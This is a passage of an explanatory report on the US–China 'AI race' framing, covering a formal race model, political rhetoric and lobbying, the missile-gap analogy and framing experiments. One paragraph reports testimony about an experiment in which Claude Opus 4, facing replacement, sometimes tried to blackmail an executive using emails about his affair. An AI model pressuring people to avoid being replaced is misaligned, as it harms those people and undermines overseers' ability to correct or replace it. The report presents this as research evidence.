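| It does not respond | 5 points | 20 points | More than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe |
| It speeds up in response | 5 points | 5 points | Worse than the catastrophe |
| It would have raced anyway | 1 point | 20 points | More than a twentieth as bad |

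The case for racing is weakest in the second row, because once the rival speeds up too, the United States takes the same extra risk for a much smaller gain. This row probably understates the risk of racing, since a faster rival would add some risk of its own. Racing looks best in the last row. If the rival was always going to race, most of the danger would exist whatever the United States did, so American restraint would achieve little.

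The answer also depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the first row, someone who thinks racing would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 0.05 to 0.1 percent would favour racing even if a rival's win were just over 1/400 as bad as the catastrophe. Two officials who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing if one of them doubts that AI is dangerous.

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, because superintelligence would give a government enormous power to coerce and manipulate people. If a rival regime won the race and could never fall, its victory might be nearly as bad as extinction. A temporary Chinese lead in military technology, or Chinese dominance of the AI market, would be far less serious. An American monopoly carries some of the same danger as a rival's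 victory, since it could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

Supporters of racing also argue that speed adds less risk than it seems to, because slowing AI would slow alignment research too, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. They say researchers learn most about alignment from the newest models, and that AI may soon do some of this research itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. A slower developer would eventually have the same models and more time to study them. They add that testing helps only if a company can stop when it finds a dangerous fault, so tests are of little use during a race.

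Aschenbrenner's answer was that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. This would help only if the American government recognised that moment and was willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also think China might attack before the United States got that far ahead.

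### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would give up. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

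Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the teams. It is the same quantity as R divided by C in the invented case. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0.25 it is a quarter as bad.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing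 only its own choice.

The formula implies that teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas when *e* is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

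Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

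This result seems to conflict with a paper by Sarah Kreps in the RAND collection. Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals' AI is, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. But she is concerned with wars started by miscalculation, whereas the model covers only accidents caused by haste. The model also leaves out inspections that let each side see how careful the other is being, and this knowledge could help both sides slow down.

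Part of the model supports Aschenbrenner. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. However, the lead is in capability, and a team that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of the safety that the lead was supposed to make possible. The model fits Amodei's position better, since keeping advanced chips from China would increase the American lead without reducing safety, and American developers could then slow down without falling behind.

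With two teams whose capabilities are public, reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.25 also cuts the chance of disaster from 42 percent to 12 percent. In practice, that would mean each government coming to see the other's success as bad but tolerable.

These percentages are not forecasts for AI. The model starts from the assumptions that the first powerful AI will be transformative and that nobody can enforce safety rules. It also caps *e* at 1, which excludes anyone who would rather die than see a rival win.

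### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could be dangerous in itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. He fears the story could still come true if people act on it.

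Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. If American officials speed up AI development because they think China is racing, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States wants to dominate them, and speed up their own development in response. The Americans will then think they were right. Talk of a race can also weaken the position of people in China who would argue for caution. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan to win the race had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

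The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. China set its goal of leading in AI before most American politicians were talking about the subject. Governments also pay attention to what their rivals do, so if Washington stopped using the word "race" but kept its controls on advanced chips, Beijing would still have a strong reason to develop its own advanced chips.

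The reply is right that changing the vocabulary would not end the rivalry, but rivals can still choose what they compete for and which risks they refuse to take, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. The objection that the race framing is self-fulfilling is therefore strongest when applied to decisions to give up safety for speed, and weaker as an explanation of the rivalry itself.

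It is hard to tell how much the story has affected China so far. The remark from Shanghai is one person's experience. The line about AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan followed years of American talk about a race, but it also followed American chip controls and DeepSeek's success, and any of these could have prompted it.

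## Race rhetoric: what leaders say and who supplies it

American talk of an AI race began slightly before July 2017, when China published its plan to lead the field. In autumn 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, then chair of the subcommittee that oversaw AI, opened a hearing by warning that ceding leadership to China, Russia and others could have "grave implications for national security", according to Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*.

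Leaders have made similar claims ever since, but they have not always meant the same thing by them.

| Statement | What was at risk | The rival | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, September 2017 | World power; Russia's sovereignty | Unnamed competitors | Mentioned in passing, as threats that are hard to predict |
| US National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Military and technological leadership | China above all, then Russia | Mostly limited to weapons, especially nuclear ones |
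| Vance, February 2025 | American leadership in technology | "Authoritarian regimes" | Set aside in favour of opportunity |
| Trump, July 2025 | Prosperity, security and "the future of civilization" | Any foreign nation, chiefly China | Largely ignored |
| Trump, September 2026 | America's position in the world | China | Denied, and also used as a reason to win |

### From Putin to Vance

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

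The remark sounds less warlike in context. Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share what it knew, according to the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). GantNews reported that he compared this to Russia's sharing of nuclear technology. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he urged the students to outdo the country's competitors and said he was not talking about enemies. Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI, so it had an interest in preventing a monopoly. But Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a country whose drones had lost would have to surrender.

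The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise it, based a detailed programme on the race with China. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Transformer describes its membership as full of industry insiders. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers, and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

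The commissioners took some dangers of AI seriously, asking the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. However, they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Loss of control over general-purpose systems played little part in their argument, which they wrote 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians had heard of that danger.

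JD Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025 at a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also said this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

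Vance called rivals "hostile foreign adversaries". According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused some authoritarian regimes of using AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. These harms had already happened, so his argument did not need a forecast about superintelligence. Leadership was only one of his themes. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists making American AI the global standard as one of four priorities from the speech. Someone could support the other three, which were avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers, without believing in a race.

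### Trump's two answers to the danger

Trump was more direct in his speech of 23 July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He said America had started the race and would win it "because we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. CBS News reported that he compared AI to a "beautiful baby" that the country had to help thrive, which he said meant allowing some regulation while cutting red tape. The written AI Action Plan he was presenting was less one-sided, since it included research on how to control AI systems.

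In September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether AI worried him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump said no, and that his concern was that failing to win would leave the country in "a very bad position". ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’* also quotes his estimate that the United States was about a year ahead of China.

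A few days later, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump gave a fuller reply at his golf course in Ireland. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen". But AP reports that he also said winning would help address the risks. These answers do not fit together well, because the second accepts some of the catastrophic risk that the first denies and makes it another reason to beat China.

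It is also unclear why a country with a year's lead could not accept some delay. If the United States slowed down enough to lose three months, and China continued at its present pace, the lead would still be about nine months. Trump could reply that he wants the largest lead possible, or that China would use the time to catch up faster, but he would then need to weigh the lost three months against whatever the delay would do for safety. The lead may also be shorter than he estimates, since by most accounts Chinese models were close behind American ones.

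Other officials have treated safety as something that only American leadership can provide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Bessent attributes the danger to a foreign government, whereas Amodei attributes it to developers who move faster than they can make their systems safe. On Bessent's view, American companies that slowed down to be careful would make the world less safe.

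### How common race language has become

The Georgetown researchers who sorted references to AI competition by purpose defined such references broadly. They included phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", and rivalry between companies as well as between states. They searched articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs and found that the number mentioning competition grew between 2012 and 2019. However, the share of all AI articles that mentioned it peaked in 2015, two years before Putin's remark, because coverage of other AI topics then grew faster.

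In the United States, people who used the idea to argue for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. The results depend a good deal on the choice of outlets. Calls to action were more common in Defense One than in Reuters because Defense One carries opinion pieces about the military. None of the three publications is typical of what most people read.

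By 2026 the phrase "AI arms race" was so common in Congress that some members were tired of it. In January, Representative Brett Guthrie said the country was "in an AI arms race with China", a statement Mollenkamp describes as routine. The same month, another Republican, Blake Moore, worried that members kept saying they had to win without asking what strategies they had. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, meanwhile, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party".

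An amateur survey from January 2026 tried to cover every sitting member of Congress. Its author spent a few hundred dollars having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much competition with China motivated their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant that China was one reason among several, and 100 meant that it was the only reason.

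Most members with usable statements brought up China. The most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat China as the only thing that mattered. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats, but included Josh Hawley, a Republican senator.

These results are useful only as a rough picture. The model found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and they may well think about AI differently from colleagues who talk about it often. A score of 0 could mean that a member had considered the rivalry and rejected it, or had never mentioned it. The author checked many quotations and some scores by hand, but nobody scored the members independently for comparison. Some labels also look doubtful. The survey described Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about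 losing to China, but in the remark it quoted, she compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked who should use it and under what rules.

This survey is not directly comparable with Schiff's earlier count, in which about 13 percent of congressional Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 used a competition frame, because the survey scores individuals rather than messages. A senator who mentioned China in one of her 50 statements about AI would count as 2 percent in a tally of messages, but could score 50 in the survey if that statement gave China as a reason for her views. Race language has probably spread since 2019, but the increase can't be measured from these figures.

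### One race, many remedies

Members of Congress who agree there is a race use it to support very different policies. Republicans have cited it in favour of lighter regulation, more coal power for data centres, and a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for critical mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to attack Trump for selling chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Mollenkamp that the competition was real, but that people use it "to unlock" other policies that need to be judged on their own merits.

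In Entman's terms, these politicians agree on the problem and its cause but not on the remedy. It is therefore hard to predict which laws someone will support just from knowing that they believe in the AI race.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing, shows how broadly the idea of a race can be applied. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI the space race of the 21st century and part of a new Cold War. He wanted advanced chips to report their location to prevent smuggling to China. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence research organisation, warned that America could fail if it took "counsel of our fears" and slowed down.

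The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, also wanted America to win, and for him, fear of China and fear of losing control of AI supported each other. He played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. His remedies included a law to make AGI follow human values, a ban on Chinese models in the federal government, and continued grants for science.

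One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argued that there were two races. In the first, the United States and China use AI as a new tool in their existing competition for economic and military power. In the second, which Beall described as "humanity against time", people try to prepare for superintelligence before it arrives. He wanted America to win the first by building quickly. For the second, he proposed a classified programme to test models for loss of control, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. The distinction is helpful, but the two races may be hard to separate, because the companies trying to win the first are also building towards superintelligence.

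Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same committee that winning was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, then his company's most advanced model, worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model had access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and said that models from every major AI company had behaved similarly.

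Clark concluded that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China. The blackmail experiment does not support that contrast, since the faulty models were American. It is more clearly a reason for America to be careful than a reason for it to come first. Clark also had other evidence. He said that DeepSeek's models posed the same risks of misuse as Anthropic's but lacked the precautions that reduced them. However, a company that adds more precautions has not necessarily solved the problem of control.

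### Who supplies the race frame

Technology companies have promoted the idea of a race. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, and Transformer found a reference to rivalry with China in each of OpenAI's policy proposals.

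Companies have also invoked rivalry with China when they faced new rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

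Campaign groups repeat the message to voters and candidates. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who share its views on AI and opposes policies that it believes would help China gain superiority.

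The July 2025 speech shows how close some of these suppliers were to the White House. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, organised the event with the co-hosts of his investors' podcast, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that officials had drawn up the plan with industry input. In Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), Trump thanks the heads of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. He says he once considered breaking up Nvidia, "before I learned the facts of life". He recalls an adviser telling him that rivals would need at least ten years to catch up with the company, even if its boss ran it incompetently. Trump says he could see why after meeting Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang.

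When the plan came out, the White House published praise for it from companies and trade groups in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic said there that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. This is more direct evidence of influence than a shared phrase would be, although Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate its part, and the recommendations it praised included safety testing.

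### The case that it is lobbying

If companies talk about China to serve their own interests, we would expect each to say that beating China requires whatever helps its business. This is roughly what has happened.

| Who | What they wanted | The link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
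| OpenAI | More data centres, more use of AI in government, fewer copyright limits on training data | Democratic AI must prevail over autocratic AI |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state laws | Such laws would let China surge ahead |
| Scale AI and Palantir | A larger military budget for AI | The country that adopts AI fastest in war will win |

Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions about the same chips. Both may be sincere, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that companies' views of the national interest match their financial interests so closely. While Palantir and Scale AI were calling for more military spending on AI, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

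Much of this case comes from Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that works on catastrophic risk and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this and criticises Amodei along with the others. It also reports that the foundation paid for research centres and fellowships whose staff influenced President Biden's policy on China, so companies have not been the only organised source of the race frame.

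### The case that people believe it

Many people who use the frame have no shares in an AI company. Cruz was warning about Chinese leadership in 2016, before most of these campaigns existed. Representative Bruce Westerman doesn't seem to be merely trying to please the industry. He has said that humankind might have been better off without AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and there is now a race to see who will win.

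The Biden administration is better evidence, because it acted on its fear of China even when this hurt a large company. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia lost access to part of one of its biggest markets. Transformer attributes the policy partly to officials who worried about AGI, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Senior officials also talked about China constantly in background conversations with reporters, where they could not win public credit for sounding tough. These conversations were not fully private, though, because the officials expected the reporters to write something.

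After Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies, and reportedly came to manage over $1.5 billion. Someone who truly expected an enormous race to build AI would probably make the same investments, so the fund is consistent with sincere belief, though critics can also say that he profits from the fear he spreads.

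Officials' demand for race language may matter as much as companies' supply of it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to something gets it done. If she is right, companies use the argument because officials already respond to it. In another decade, a company that wanted easier permits for data centres might have talked about jobs instead. Companies seem to have spread the race framing and used it to promote their own policy proposals, but there is little sign that they created the fear behind it.

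### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race with a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a dangerous gap that month and again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

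As with AI, some of the people who supplied the warning had something to gain. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy. Democrats could use the gap against President Eisenhower, a Republican. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish them without revealing the secret flights.

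Then the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from satellites. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians often put the number of Soviet missiles ready for use at about four. The United States already had several dozen, so the gap was in its favour.

The American buildup continued despite the new count. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 shorter-range missiles on submarines. The government also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and the Air Force had asked for many more, so fear of a gap explains only part of the buildup. But the early alarm had helped create programmes that could continue after the evidence for it disappeared. The Soviet Union tried to reduce its disadvantage by placing missiles in Cuba in 1962, then built its own large force, and by about 1970 it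 had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The 1958 estimate described what the Soviet Union was able to build, but politicians used it as a forecast of what it would build. People make the same mistake about AI when they treat China's ability to pursue superintelligence as proof that it has decided to. Assuming the worst was also harmful, because the American buildup gave the Soviet Union another reason to build.

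The comparison with the missile gap fails in other ways. In 1958 the claim was that America was behind, whereas Trump said in 2026 that America was ahead and had to stay there. Evidence that the rival trailed would have refuted the 1958 claim, but it supports the first half of Trump's. China's AI abilities are also better known than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can test a published Chinese model and see that the competition is real.

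Rockets designed as missiles could also launch satellites, but the hundreds of missiles kept armed for war had no civilian use. A country that built too much AI out of fear might still get better medicines and software from it. And governments ordered the missiles, whereas private companies were already building AI for customers.

Satellite photographs are the hardest evidence from the missile-gap debate to replace in the debate about AI. In 1961 a count of launch sites could settle most of the argument, because a nuclear missile on a military launch site had only one plausible purpose. A satellite can also find a large Chinese data centre, but the picture will not show whether its owners are trying to build superintelligence or running software for factories.

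## Experiments and polls: do frames change minds?

Politicians and companies have talked about an AI race for a decade, presumably in part because they think it persuades people, but their speeches can't show whether it does. Researchers get closer to an answer by giving different messages to groups chosen at random and comparing what people say or do afterwards. Most of these experiments on AI have tested warnings about jobs, bias or extinction on members of the public, and very few have tested the race frame.

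### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of an AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the hypothesis with 10,800 people. The researchers ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

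Participants read five news headlines, each with its opening lines. Depending on their group, the headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

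Participants then rated AI's possible effects. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

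| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. In February they also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May favours the hypothesis, but it narrowly missed significance and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The published June figures imply that the true effect on the impact rating was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore seems unlikely, at least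 among people who read five headlines once.

In June, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than biased software. Many people may have given both a high score. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have given it a low rating.

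These experiments are good evidence against the claim that catastrophe headlines make the public care less about present harms. They can't show whether governments are distracted, because none of the participants had to give anything up. A person can worry about biased software and extinction at once, but an agency with 20 testers has to decide which problem to assign them to. The British House of Lords had this kind of distraction in mind when it said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

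To test that claim, researchers would need to compare budgets and staff before and after officials began framing AI as a catastrophic risk. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work in 2025 but also took on criminal misuse, so the change is not a clear case of catastrophic risk displacing present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

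### Emails to 7,300 legislators' offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on US state lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. An email contained a story, expert information or only some background on the think tank, and each type had two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics. One story was about the growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

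An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Compared with the background emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 30 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, a 34 percent rise would mean about 40 responded to a story.

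Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. This is some evidence that mentioning China is not an unusually good way to get officials' attention. However, state legislators have little to do with defence or export controls, so a story about China may have been less relevant to them than to a US senator. None of the emails warned about loss of control, and they were sent a year before ChatGPT came out.

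An office that clicks also hasn't committed to anything. A legislator might read about Williams's arrest out of curiosity and then vote against limits on facial recognition. The experiment therefore measures attention, which campaigners need first, but doesn't show whether either frame changed anyone's vote.

Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more, which suggests that outsiders have a better chance of influencing officials before they have settled views on a subject. That period may be ending. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report a follow-up survey that found broad support for AI policy in both parties, though only 129 legislators took part, about 2 percent of those invited. But they also studied debates over state laws and concluded that cooperation became harder as AI became attached to issues on which the parties already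 disagreed and as lobbyists became better organised, so a frame that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 might not do so now.

### Whose messages does Congress follow?

Members of Congress hear about AI from many people at once, so researchers can't assign them frames in the same way. Schiff instead looked at whether they posted more about AI on Twitter in the weeks when the public did, from 2017 to 2019. When public messages about AI were one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than its weekly average of 6.7, a rise of 22 percent. The rise was 20 percent for messages about innovation, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition with other countries, but the last two were not statistically significant.

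Yet the competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of congressional messages about AI in those three years. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and geopolitical experts instead of the public. This would fit the earlier evidence that companies and security officials supplied much of the race language.

Schiff's model could easily have missed some public influence, though, because all the members of Congress together posted fewer than one message a week that used the competition frame. "The public" here also means people who used the hashtag #AI, who were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters. That may be why only about 5 percent of their messages dealt with ethics.

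### Which warnings make people act?

Many people who agree with a warning do nothing about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people to find out which would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

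Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

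Warnings about AI-built weapons of mass destruction scored moderately and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so people did not simply reject warnings about mass death. They may find a weapon easier to picture than a system that nobody can control, and a weapon also involves an enemy who might use it. This explanation doesn't depend on construal level theory.

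The method can only rank the 18 messages against each other, so it can't measure how many people any of them would persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs seldom saw the issue as political and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The researchers did not test a message about China, so it is unclear how the race frame would have ranked.

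For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could choose a real petition to sign on Change.org.

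In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views. These are moderate effects for a three-paragraph text.

A statement that was not pessimistic made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Across the survey, about 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Just over half of the signers chose the balanced petition, which asked for policies to promote AI as well as protect workers.

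Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties rarely campaign on AI. A politician who raises the subject may change opinions without gaining active supporters. The statements also had more effect on people who started with the opposite view, which brought the two sides closer together. Parties usually look for issues that divide voters. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns jobs and the economy, so a warning about war or extinction might work differently.

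A frame can also reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

### Does mentioning China change people's views?

In a good test of the race frame, researchers would tell one group that China is close behind the United States in AI, tell another that the United States has no serious rival, and tell a third nothing about other countries. They would then ask all three groups about spending, regulation and cooperation. Few published experiments come close to this design.

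The nearest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a survey report that a research group then at Oxford published in January 2019. All the participants, who were American, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
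- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning, and called for people to use AI for the good of all humanity.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

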